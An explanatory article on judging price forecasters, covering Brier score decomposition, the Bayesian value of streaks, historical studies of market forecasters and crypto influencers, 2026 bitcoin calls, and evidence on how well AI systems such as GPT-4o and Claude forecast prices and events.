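A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by failing to tell likely rises from unlikely ones, or by telling them apart but attaching the wrong probabilities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these causes by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. The table below applies his method to 200 hypothetical weekly forecasts of whether a cryptocurrency would rise. It rose in 105 of those weeks, or 52.5%.

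| Stated chance | Forecasts | Rises | Share that rose | Squared gap from the stated chance | Squared gap from 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.0056 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 70% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.0006 |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.0056 |

Calibration error is the average of the fifth column, weighted by the number of forecasts, and comes to 0.0293. It would be zero if the coin had risen after 30% of the 30% forecasts, 50% of the 50% forecasts, and so on. Resolution is the weighted average of the last column, 0.0026. It measures how far the forecaster separated good weeks from bad ones, so a higher figure is better. Uncertainty is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.2494, which depends only on how often the coin rose and is the score of someone who always states the base rate. The three parts combine as

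Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution = 0.2494 + 0.0293 − 0.0026 = 0.276

The forecaster scored worse than a coin flip, almost entirely because they were overconfident. The asset did rise more often when they were more optimistic, but their stated probabilities ran from 30% to 90%, while the actual frequency of a rise ran only from 45% to 60%.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains how to calculate the same parts by scoring a corrected set of forecasts. Replacing 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% lowers the Brier score from 0.276 to 0.247. That improvement is the calibration error, and the remaining advantage over the base rate is the resolution. Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but can't improve resolution. An overconfident forecaster with real information is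 therefore still useful to somebody who knows how much to discount their claims, but one who always repeats the base rate adds no information, even if perfectly calibrated.

In this table, though, the forecaster's resolution of 0.0026 may be due to chance. The share of rises will differ between groups by luck alone, and with four groups and 200 independent forecasts, this produces a higher average resolution, about 0.0037. But the forecaster's calibration error is more than seven times what luck would give a well-calibrated forecaster. The record is good evidence of overconfidence but no evidence of an ability to pick the right weeks, so the base rate would be a safer guide for next week's forecast than the corrected probabilities.

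## Judging a confident forecaster's record

People who are sure a coin will rise often point to an earlier call that came true. One correct call is weak evidence of skill, because someone guessing would be right about half the time. A long streak can also be weaker evidence than it seems, especially when many people make forecasts and the public notices only the successful forecasters.

### What a streak is worth

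Suppose skilled forecasters are right 60% of the time, which would be a remarkable edge for bitcoin, and everybody else guesses and is right 50% of the time. A skilled forecaster is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely as a guesser to get a call right, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely to get it wrong. By Bayes' rule, each correct call multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 1.2, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.8.

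Ten successes out of ten multiply the odds that the forecaster is skilled by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. A listener who started at a 1% probability of skill (odds of 1 to 99) should now have odds of about 6 to 99, or a probability of about 6%.

| Record | Odds multiplied by | Belief in skill, starting from 1% | Belief in skill, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 1.2 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 10 out of 10 | 6.2 | 6% | 41% |
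| 60 out of 100 | 7.5 | 7% | 45% |
| 120 out of 200 | 56 | 36% | 86% |
| 180 out of 300 | 420 | 81% | 98% |

Sixty right out of a hundred is slightly better evidence than ten out of ten, although it sounds much less impressive.

Among 1,024 people guessing whether a price will rise or fall, on average one will get ten calls in a row right by luck. If 1% of 1,024 forecasters are skilled enough to be right 60% of the time, there is only about a 6% chance that any of those ten or so people will have a perfect record. A perfect record is therefore about 16 times as likely to come from a guesser as from a skilled forecaster. A swindler can also create one by telling 512 people that a price will rise and another 512 that it will fall, then repeating the split each round among only those who got the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct forecasts and may be willing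 to pay for the eleventh.

Ten correct calls in a row could also come from a forecaster much better than 60%. Someone who is right 90% of the time is about 360 times as likely as a guesser to have such a streak. But forecasters that good should be far rarer than those who are right 60% of the time, given how little of bitcoin's movement any model has predicted. If one forecaster in 10,000 is right 90% of the time and the rest guess, the chance that a forecaster with this streak is the skilled kind is only about 3%.

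This assumes that rises and falls are equally common. In a market where 60% of periods bring a rise, somebody who always says "up" is right 60% of the time and as likely as the skilled forecaster to make ten correct calls in a row.

### Grading stock market forecasters

The American economist Alfred Cowles began collecting forecasts at the end of 1927 and tested both stock picks and predictions of the whole market in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). Sixteen financial services made about 7,500 stock recommendations between 1928 and 1932, and their picks did 1.43% a year worse than the average stock, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. The stocks that twenty fire insurance companies chose for themselves did 1.20% a year worse than the average.

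Cowles found that 24 publications that predicted the market did 4% a year worse than the average of random forecasts. He then generated 24 records of random decisions. The best of these equaled the best real record, but the worst real records were worse than chance could easily explain. According to The Irrelevant Investor, a blog that quotes these findings, the publications made sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones in 1931, when the market fell 54%. The 4% shortfall may therefore reflect habitual optimism during a historic crash, and the same optimism might have beaten random forecasts in a boom.

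*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) followed 11 of the forecasters for up to 15½ years. Two readers independently graded how bullish each forecast was, because the wording was often so vague that a forecaster could dispute any single reading. Cowles imagined an investor who put everything into stocks after a fully bullish forecast, nothing after a fully bearish one, and something in between otherwise. The benchmark was an investor who always kept half their money in stocks.

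The 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year and the worst trailed it by 5.62%. Cowles thought luck could produce this spread. Of 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, although the market ended the period about a third lower than it began. Cowles suggested that readers prefer good news and that a gloomy forecaster might not stay in business.

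Cowles traced the best forecaster's record back to 1903 and found that following its advice for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% from holding the stocks in the Dow Jones index. He thought this was not entirely luck, because stock prices had tended to keep moving in the same direction from one month to the next. In a century of data, 62.5% of monthly changes were in the same direction as the month before.

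Part of that pattern arose because Cowles used monthly average prices. The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that when a random walk is averaged over each period, successive changes in the averages have a correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation, successive changes have the same sign 58% of the time. The 40-year record is still the best evidence of skill in the study, though Cowles examined it because it had already come first out of 11.

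He was less impressed by William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, who made 90 predictions of market changes over 26 years and got 45 right and 45 wrong. Following them would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow. Dimanid and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, report a later objection that this comparison ignored risk. An investor who follows bearish calls holds cash part of the time, which carries less risk, so a lower return doesn't show whether the calls were good.

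### Market gurus since 1998

CXO Advisory, an American investment research firm, has graded public forecasts of the US stock market in two batches. The first, described in *Guru Grades* (2026), covers 6,582 forecasts that 68 experts made from the end of 1998 to 2012. The average expert was right 47.4% of the time. To avoid rewarding people just for being bullish, the firm compared each forecast with the market's normal gain. A bullish six-month forecast counted as wrong if the market rose only 1%, because the normal gain over six months is about 4%.

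As of December 2, 2026, 42% of the 1,222 forecasts in the second batch, which starts in 2022, were right. Predicting on the same dates that stocks would rise would have been right 62% of the time, and only one of the 21 graded experts did better.

The experts' 42% is about what guessing would have scored, even though it is below 50%. Under the same rules, bullish calls were right 62% of the time and bearish calls only 23%, so some outcomes must have counted against both. Someone who flipped a coin between the two would have scored about (62% + 23%)/2 = 42.5%. About 47% of the experts' graded calls were bullish, and that mix should score about 41% without any skill.

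The economist Ed Yardeni came first, with 71% of 51 calls right. About 78% of his calls were bullish, and random calls with the same bullish share would have been right 53% of the time. He beat that benchmark by about 2.5 standard errors, which would be impressive for one forecaster chosen in advance. But the best of 21 forecasters without skill would do that well about one time in seven, or more often if their forecasts overlap.

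Eight experts appear in both batches, which allows a small test of whether success lasts. Louis Navellier was right on 60% of 152 forecasts in the first batch and 46% of 48 in the second. His mostly bullish forecasts in the second batch would be expected to score 58% without any skill. Steven Jon Kaplan's score fell from 32% to 14%, and Steve Saville's barely changed, from 24% to 25%. Both were overwhelmingly bearish in a rising market, so their low scores are better evidence of a fixed opinion than of worse-than-chance judgment.

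### Ranges that are too narrow

Finance professionals are also overconfident about how far the market might move. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys, mostly of chief financial officers at American companies. Respondents gave a low and a high estimate of the S&P 500's return over the next year, chosen so that the actual return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low estimate and a one-in-ten chance of rising above the high one. The actual return should therefore fall between the two estimates 80% of the time.

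The actual return fell within the forecast range in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because only 5% to 8% of the people invited usually answered and everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return. But the ranges were clearly too narrow by historical standards. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns covered 42.2 points.

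Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the data in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found that the hit rate since 2011 was even lower, at 24.0%. The CFOs' average predicted return of about 5% matched the market's, but their ranges implied a volatility of 5.5% when the true figure was 17.1%. If returns were normally distributed with the true volatility, a correctly centered range of the average width would contain them about 32% of the time, close to the 31.5% observed over the whole period.

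Experience helped CFOs only a little. After a return fell outside their forecast range, they widened the next range by about two percentage points, but by their ninth miss they no longer widened it.

A bitcoin forecaster has to allow for much larger moves. If bitcoin costs $60,000, its annual volatility is 62% and the median forecast is no change, an 80% range for its price a year later runs from about $27,000 to $133,000. Somebody who gives a range of $80,000 to $100,000 with 80% confidence is claiming to predict the price far more precisely than that volatility justifies.

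### Influencers and crypto promoters

Four accounting researchers studied about 36,000 tweets from the two years ending in December 2022, in which 180 prominent crypto influencers mentioned more than 1,600 coins. The average coin gained 1.83% in a day, according to the Kelley School of Business, where three of the researchers worked. The average return was −6.53% after 30 days and −18.90% after 90 days, one of the researchers writes in ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023). Returns were worse when the influencer claimed to be an expert. Only 15% of the tweets were negative, according to The Evidence-Based Investor's *What happens when you follow Kim Kardashian’s crypto advice?*.

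These figures don't prove that influencers chose worse coins than a random buyer would have, because the crypto market crashed in 2022 and most new tokens lose value within three months. The quick gain followed by a loss is more informative, because it is what would happen if followers bought after the tweet and briefly pushed the price up. A promoter who already owned the coin could sell to them.

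*Finfluencers*, a study of stock tips by Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, separates skill from market movements better because it measured returns beyond what general market factors could explain. It estimated that 28% of influencers on the social media platform StockTwits were skilled, with picks that gained 2.6% a month on this measure, while 56% were worse than unskilled, with picks that lost 2.3% a month. The sample covered 29,477 accounts between July 2013 and January 2017, according to LeCompte's *Stocktwits Tweeters as Investing Experts*.

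This challenges the 1% starting belief. With a starting belief of 28%, ten correct calls out of ten would raise the probability of skill to 71%. However, picking stocks that beat the market is a different task from predicting whether bitcoin will rise. Kakhbod and colleagues also found that less skilled influencers had larger followings, so a popular influencer is less likely to be skilled than one picked at random.

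### Bitcoin calls in 2026

Several forecasters looked wrong and then right, or the reverse, as bitcoin's price moved in 2026. *Markus Thielen Sees Btc Price Falling Toward $55,000* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Thielen, of the crypto research firm 10x Research, said on June 24 that bitcoin could fall below $60,000 to $55,000, with a low between late August and October. On July 4 he lowered his target to between $46,000 and $47,000 and forecast a recovery to between $60,000 and $65,000 by the end of the year.

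By October 7 bitcoin was at about $86,000, and its low for the year so far was $57,717, on June 30. In *10x Research Forecast Bitcoin Could Fall to $46,000, but What Really Happened?*, Daodu (2026) treated both forecasts as failures. Bitcoin then crashed to about $41,000 in December.

In February, Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered cut his near-term bitcoin target to $50,000, but on June 12 he wrote that "winter is over" and that bitcoin had already bottomed at $59,000. Daodu reported on August 10 that Galaxy Research expected a low between $40,000 and $46,000 in the last quarter of the year.

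| Forecast | Verdict on October 7 | Verdict on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendrick, February: $50,000 in the near term | Not reached | Reached about ten months later |
| Kendrick, June 12: the low was $59,000 | About 2% too high | About 44% too high |
| Thielen, June 24: a low of $55,000 by October | Not reached | Reached after the deadline |
| Thielen, July 4: a low of $46,000–47,000, then $60,000–65,000 by year-end | Not reached | Low reached and passed, recovery still to come |
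| Galaxy: a low of $40,000–46,000 in the last quarter | Not reached | Right so far |

Thielen's July forecast could now be counted as a success or a failure. The price fell as he predicted, but further than he said, and the crash followed a warning about encryption, whereas he had based his forecast on a strong dollar, high interest rates and an Elliott wave chart pattern. From $44,600 on December 5, bitcoin had about a 3% chance of ending the year above $60,000 if annualized volatility was 62%, or 11% if it was 100%.

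Bitcoin was also more likely than not to reach each of his targets by chance. Assuming 62% volatility and no expected gain, it had about an 80% chance of touching $55,000 between June 24 and the end of October, a target he missed, and about a 60% chance of touching $46,500 between early July and the end of the year.

Galaxy's forecast was harder to get right. Based on volatility alone, there was about a 17% chance on August 10 that bitcoin's lowest price over the rest of the year would be between $40,000 and $46,000. This counts in Galaxy's favor, but other analysts had named $46,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $59,000, so at least one forecaster was likely to look prescient wherever the price stopped falling.

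In 2026, the creator of stock-to-flow, who posts as PlanB, was still promoting targets of $250,000 to $1 million for the 2024–2028 halving cycle, according to Baquero. Individual posts received more than 500,000 views, although the formula had failed its out-of-sample test. A version that PlanB published in April 2020 had valued bitcoin at $288,000 for the previous cycle, but the price never reached $75,000 in that cycle.

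Baquero describes how the claim changed as earlier forecasts failed, first from particular prices to averages over a whole halving period, and then from price to "value", so that a low price could mean that bitcoin was undervalued. A forecast of an average can still be checked. For the price to average $250,000 between the April 2024 halving and the next one, expected around April 2028, it would have to average about $490,000 from December 2026 onward, even if it had stayed at its record of $126,080 until then. A claim about value can be checked only if it gives a date by which the price should catch up.

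### How a record can mislead

A forecaster who guesses will be right about 50 times out of 100. If the forecaster deletes a third of the 50 failures, 50 successes and about 33 failures remain, a hit rate of 60%. If the forecaster instead extends the deadline once for every failed call, and each then has an even chance of success, the hit rate rises to 75%.

Few forecasters publish everything they have predicted. Swedroe's *Checking In With The ‘Gurudex’* quotes the financial columnist Jason Zweig, who wrote that "pigs will fly" before an analyst releases a full list. CXO Advisory looked for dated archives that nobody had filtered afterward, and preferred public ones because regular readers would probably notice changes. Even so, some links in its first study no longer work.

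Ranges can also be too wide, the opposite of the problem in the CFO surveys. A forecast of "between $20,000 and $300,000" will probably turn out right but is of little use. Statisticians use an interval score to penalize both faults. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For stock returns with the average and volatility in the CFO data, the typical 14.5-point range has an expected score of about 90, against 60 for a range of 42.2 points. A 200-point range would almost always contain the outcome, but its score would be 200.

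Owning the asset gives a forecaster a reason to talk the price up, whatever they believe. An owner may still be sincere, since people tend to buy what they expect to rise, and ownership alone doesn't make the forecast wrong. Hidden payment is worse because listeners can't take it into account. ProMarket reports that in March 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged eight celebrities with promoting crypto tokens without disclosing that they were paid, and that Kim Kardashian had earlier settled a similar case for $1.26 million.

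Media attention also distorts how a forecaster's record appears. CXO Advisory notes that the media may start quoting an expert after one dramatic success and stop after a series of failures. Someone who discovers a forecaster through a famous call should judge only the calls made after it, just as someone who discovers a coin because it tripled should ignore that rise.

### Private knowledge and rare large gains

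A confident forecaster may reply that their hit rate doesn't matter because they know something the market doesn't. Some people do have such information. In 2022 American authorities charged Ishan Wahi, a former manager at the exchange Coinbase, with telling his brother and a friend which tokens the exchange was about to list. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the brother and friend had traded at least 25 tokens ahead of the announcements, and Wahi later pleaded guilty.

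The case shows what private knowledge tends to look like. The knowledge concerned specific events a few days away, and it worked repeatedly. Those who had it kept quiet, because telling the public would have raised the price before they could buy. Publicly promising that a coin will multiply over several years is very different behavior.

A forecaster with lawful private information, such as unpublished research, could demonstrate it by predicting both the price and the event that the information concerns. If they can't reveal the forecast yet, they can post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast's text that makes later changes detectable. They should also say how many forecasts they have hashed, since anybody could post a hundred hashes and reveal only the successful forecasts.

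The other common reply is that most picks will fail but one enormous gain will cover the losses. Hit rates are a poor test of this claim, because a good investor in new tokens could be wrong nine times out of ten. The right test is to compare the total return on every pick, including those that became worthless, with the return from buying the same kind of token at random.

Consider a case in which one token in a hundred rises fiftyfold and a forecaster claims that 5% of their picks will do so. Someone who picks 20 tokens at random has an 18% chance of holding at least one winner. Exactly one winner in 20 picks is only about twice as likely if the forecaster's claim is true as it is if the picks are random. Five winners in 100 would be about 60 times as likely, but that comparison is valid only if the forecaster published all 100 picks beforehand.

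### What a public bet proves

Both sides of a bet must agree on its terms, and exaggerating their confidence can lose them money. Somebody who risks $3 to win $1 must believe they have at least a 75% chance of winning if money is their only motive, but people often have other motives. The outcome of one bet is also only one observation.

In March 2023, during a run of American bank failures, the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. James Medlock, a Twitter user who had offered to bet against hyperinflation in the United States, took the other side. Srinivasan put up $1 million, and Medlock put up one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000. At 62% annualized volatility, the price would have had to rise by about 12 standard deviations to reach $1 million in that time.

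The terms were strange for someone who wanted to profit from that belief. If Srinivasan won, he would gain one bitcoin worth about $1 million. Spending his $1 million on bitcoin instead would have bought about 38 coins, worth about $38 million at that price, and he would have kept most of his money if the price stayed flat.

He conceded in May, with bitcoin at about $28,000, and paid $1.5 million in total to Medlock, a charity and bitcoin developers. He said he had burned the money to draw attention to the state of the economy. The bet showed that he would spend a lot of money to get attention, but it is weaker evidence of what he thought would happen. Bitcoin rose about 8%, and he had predicted a rise, so a record that counted only direction would list the bet as a success.

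### Questions to ask

The questions below start with the quickest to answer. A forecaster who can't answer the first two hasn't yet made a forecast that anyone can judge.

1. What price do you expect, by what date and on which exchange or index?
2. How likely is it, and what probability would volatility or market prices give?
3. Where and when did you first publish this forecast, and have you changed it since?
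4. Where is the full list of your past forecasts, including the failures?
5. How would someone who always said "up", or always gave the base rate, have scored on the same questions?
6. How many of those forecasts did you make after the call that made you known?
7. Do you own the asset, and is anybody paying you to discuss it?
8. What do you know that other traders don't, and why hasn't it already moved the price?
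9. What would persuade you before the deadline that you were wrong?
10. At what odds would you bet, and would you make more money if you simply bought the asset?

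## How AI systems do at forecasting prices

By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting world events about as accurately as skilled people. There is much less evidence that they can predict whether a price will rise. Many investors consult them anyway. In a 2024 survey of people who use AI tools, two thirds said ChatGPT had helped them make investment decisions, according to Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*

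### Results on world events

Most AI forecasters use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually add search tools so the model can research a question before it gives a probability. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that such systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. It was the first time an AI had won the contest, which is open to both people and machines.

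A high place in the Cup partly reflects how many questions a forecaster answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude model with news search came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the model was also 33rd among those 54.

In a separate Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

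Few of these questions concern prices. *FutureEval Spring Results* lists 17 categories for the spring edition, from elections to space, and only one is cryptocurrencies. The professionals answered 99 questions, so an even spread would mean about six on crypto, some of which might not involve a price. Distinguishing a 55% hit rate from a coin flip takes far more data, about 780 independent calls.

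The skills that win these contests may also be less useful for prices. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits the bots' success mainly to fast, thorough research. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few human forecasters would do that much research. But thousands of traders already look for anything that could move bitcoin's price, so even excellent research may find only what the price already reflects. Research could help more with a small token that few people follow.

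### Stock prices in ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that includes share prices. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases, including Yahoo! Finance.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to write its database questions from templates. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Share prices suit this format because the program can look up the answer later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years away.

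By July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on database questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That ranking combines share prices with economic statistics, conflict data and Wikipedia facts, and the announcement has no separate result for share prices. The comparison is also partly extrapolated, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024.

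A forecaster can get a good combined score without any skill at predicting share prices. In 2024 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 on database questions. If a fifth of those questions were about shares and the superforecasters did no better than a coin flip on them, they would still score 0.118 overall by averaging 0.085 on the other questions. An AI system could then overtake them by improving only on the other questions.

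Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that database questions favor AI because they have long histories and clear base rates. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the argument is reasonable. But knowing base rates helps little with individual shares. Bessembinder found that 55.7% of American stocks rose over a year, and always giving that probability would earn a Brier score of about 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

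Even with separate scores for shares, detecting a modest edge would take years. Each round has about 50 share questions, and shares tend to rise and fall together. If the returns of any two shares have a correlation of 0.3, 50 calls for the same week contain about as much information as five independent ones. With a new round every two weeks, collecting the equivalent of 780 independent calls at the seven-day horizon would take about six years.

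In the other half of ForecastBench, forecasters see a recent market or crowd estimate for each question, so their forecasts can be compared with that estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of entries tested. The system from the company Cassi came closest. Its advantage would have been convincing if it had been the only entry tested, and there is some reason to treat it that way, because the institute had singled it out weeks earlier.

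The institute also ran its own simpler models with and without the market estimate. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, little better than a coin flip's 50, and 68.1 with it. Copying the estimate unchanged would have scored about 71. These models lacked the research tools of the best entries, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. But they show that a model can look skilled because it was given a good forecast to start from.

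### Crypto questions on Polymarket

Few tests report a separate result for crypto, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) does. The researchers sampled 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and gave six language models only the wording of each question, with no news or market prices. About half of the questions had resolved on or after June 30, 2025. On those, four versions of Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of questions that resolved Yes would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models improved on the base rate by 11% to 15%.

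Newer versions of Claude did not do significantly better than older ones. The study also tested two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model. The larger one did about as well as predicting the base rate, and the smaller one did worse.

On about 178 crypto questions, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.164 and 0.176. These are better than the overall scores, but the crypto questions may have been easier. The 0.216 benchmark covers all topics. A benchmark for crypto alone would depend on the share of those questions that resolved Yes, because always forecasting the true base rate q gives a Brier score of q(1 − q).

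| Share of crypto questions that resolved Yes | Score from always stating that share | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.128 | 0.164 |
| 21% | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| 32% | 0.218 | 0.164 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.164 |

The same score of 0.164 would therefore be poor in the first row, ordinary in the second and impressive in the last two. Some of the crypto questions may not have been about prices. On those that were, a model could do well by giving low probabilities to distant price targets, which requires estimating volatility but not predicting direction.

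The models also had no current information. A system that can look up today's price and recent volatility should do better on price targets than one given only the question.

### What GPT-4o made of past returns

Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, forecasts stock returns. They chose 500 monthly stock returns at random from 1926 to 2023. For each one, they gave the model the stock's previous ten years of monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next return and give a range with an 80% chance of containing it.

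GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0% a month, but the stocks returned 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those returns are about 27% and 14%. Part of the gap arose because the model forecast negative returns too rarely.

If monthly returns have the 18.1% standard deviation found in Bessembinder's data, an average of 500 stock returns has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The error may be smaller here, since stocks with ten years of history are probably less volatile than average. The comparison with the past returns is more informative. Those averaged 1.38% a month, and GPT-4o forecast more than that even though it was given the figures.

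GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the actual return 69% of the time, compared with 36% for chief financial officers forecasting the S&P 500. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have done better than GPT-4o, containing the actual return 78% of the time. Most of GPT-4o's misses were large gains, with 19% of returns above its ranges and 11% below. A similar error would matter more for new tokens, whose average return depends heavily on a few enormous gains.

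GPT-4o also extrapolated from recent trends. In 1,283 contests, it ranked ten stocks by their likely return over the next week, based on their returns over the previous twelve weeks. It tended to rank recent winners higher, but in these data recent winners tended to fall back, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. People who had entered the same contests made a similar mistake. The most effective remedy was to have the model review research on this bias and then write its own better instructions, but this reduced the tendency by only about 30%.

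GPT-4o is an old model as of late 2026. Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro when those models forecast the stock market as a whole, but newer systems have replaced them too. Current models may no longer behave this way, given how much they have improved at forecasting in general. They can also write and run a short program to calculate the historical percentiles, which would probably fix most of the problem with the ranges. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the results are a reason to check a chatbot's forecast for optimism after a strong run, but weak evidence about how the newest models will forecast.

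### Models that may know the answer

Chen and colleagues left company names out of their data because GPT-4o might otherwise have identified the stocks. A language model's training text includes old news and prices, so a model trained in 2025 may have learned whether bitcoin rose in a particular week of 2023. This problem, called look-ahead bias, can make a test on past prices worthless.

A model can score well on past prices by remembering only a few of them. If it remembers what happened on one day in ten and guesses on the others, it will be right 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% of the time. That is about as good as the better out-of-sample results for daily bitcoin forecasts, but the model would be useless for predicting tomorrow's price. Telling it to ignore what it remembers does not solve the problem, since Li and colleagues cite research in which such instructions failed to reproduce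 real ignorance of later events.

Their own study shows how hard the problem is to avoid. They treated questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as new to the models, but their table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data as running until January 2026, so it could have included the answers to some of the questions. This seems to have made little difference, because Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025.

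Removing names works for a column of returns but is harder for news, since a headline about a product launch or a bankruptcy can identify the company without naming it. Another approach is to restrict what the model can look up. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test by the company FutureSearch in which AI systems answer 1,907 resolved questions using a frozen copy of the internet, so researchers can score the answers immediately. The model may still remember outcomes from its training data, so that data must also end before the events in question.

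Live tests such as ForecastBench avoid both problems, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. But one-year forecasts take a year to score, and a single set may cover only one kind of market. For example, a live test of bitcoin forecasts between early November and early December 2026, when the price halved, would have favored any system that usually predicted falls.

### News and trading profits

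The best published evidence that language models can predict returns comes from news. Chen and colleagues cite three studies, the first by Lopez-Lira and Tang in 2023, in which GPT models predicted daily stock returns from headlines. Another study, by Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), found that the mood of social media posts about trading, as measured by language models, also helped predict returns.

These results are plausible because the model only has to identify whether a headline is good or bad news before the price has fully adjusted, without predicting any events.

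The advantage fades as prices catch up, so it helps little with a forecast for next year. A 2023 study by Bybee, which inferred models' expectations from newspaper articles over longer periods, found that the models extrapolated from past events much as people do.

Any trader can also run the same models on the same news, so an edge measured on headlines from several years ago is a poor estimate of the edge that remains in late 2026. Any remaining edge is probably in shares and tokens that are expensive to trade.

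Some companies say their systems already make money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which holds some shares and bets against others so that its returns depend little on the market's overall direction.

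The first claim would be hard to explain by luck if it were about one gambler chosen in advance. An unskilled gambler making fair bets has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But Alexander heard about this account because it had done well, and anyone who loses $35 can easily try again. Kalshi also covers far more than prices, so even real skill there might have nothing to do with predicting bitcoin.

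The second claim is about prices, but luck could explain it more easily. If the portfolio and the stock market had the same average return, each had a volatility of 16%, and they moved independently, the portfolio would beat the market by at least 25 percentage points in about one year out of seven. Alexander acknowledges that the result could be luck but believes the founders, partly because the second company reported similar success on prediction markets. Even a real market-neutral profit would not show that the system can predict whether the market will rise.

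### When several chatbots agree

Someone who asks five chatbots about bitcoin and gets the same answer from all of them may feel more confident, but the answers are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, and if they search the web, they will probably find the same articles and repeat the same analysts' targets. In the Polymarket study, the models' squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62. If chatbots' bitcoin forecasts are as closely related, the formula for equivalent independent cases gives

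5 / (1 + 4 × 0.62) ≈ 1.4

Five chatbots would thus provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. If each were right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, agreement among all five on a rise would increase its probability from 50% to 73%. With only 1.4 independent opinions at the same accuracy, the probability would be about 57%. These figures are rough, because errors are also correlated when some questions are harder for everybody.

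Adding more models can make a forecast worse. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer comparison, a team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points per question.

Correlated forecasts also fail together. If five chatbots had predicted in early October 2026, when bitcoin was at about $86,000, that it would end the year higher, all five would have looked badly wrong by December 5, when it was at $44,600. The price would have had to almost double in the remaining 26 days for them to be right. One such failure is weak evidence about their skill, since few forecasters of any kind expected the crash. Standard Chartered cut its year-end target from $100,000 to $60,000 only after the encryption scare, according to 凤凰网.

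Chatbots don't always predict a rise. On October 23, *Where Could Bitcoin End October?* (Daodu, 2026) reported that ChatGPT expected bitcoin to end the month near $80,000, with a 25% chance of a gain for October. This forecast is more useful than a bare "up" or "down" because it includes a deadline and a probability, and a forecaster can check it against volatility.

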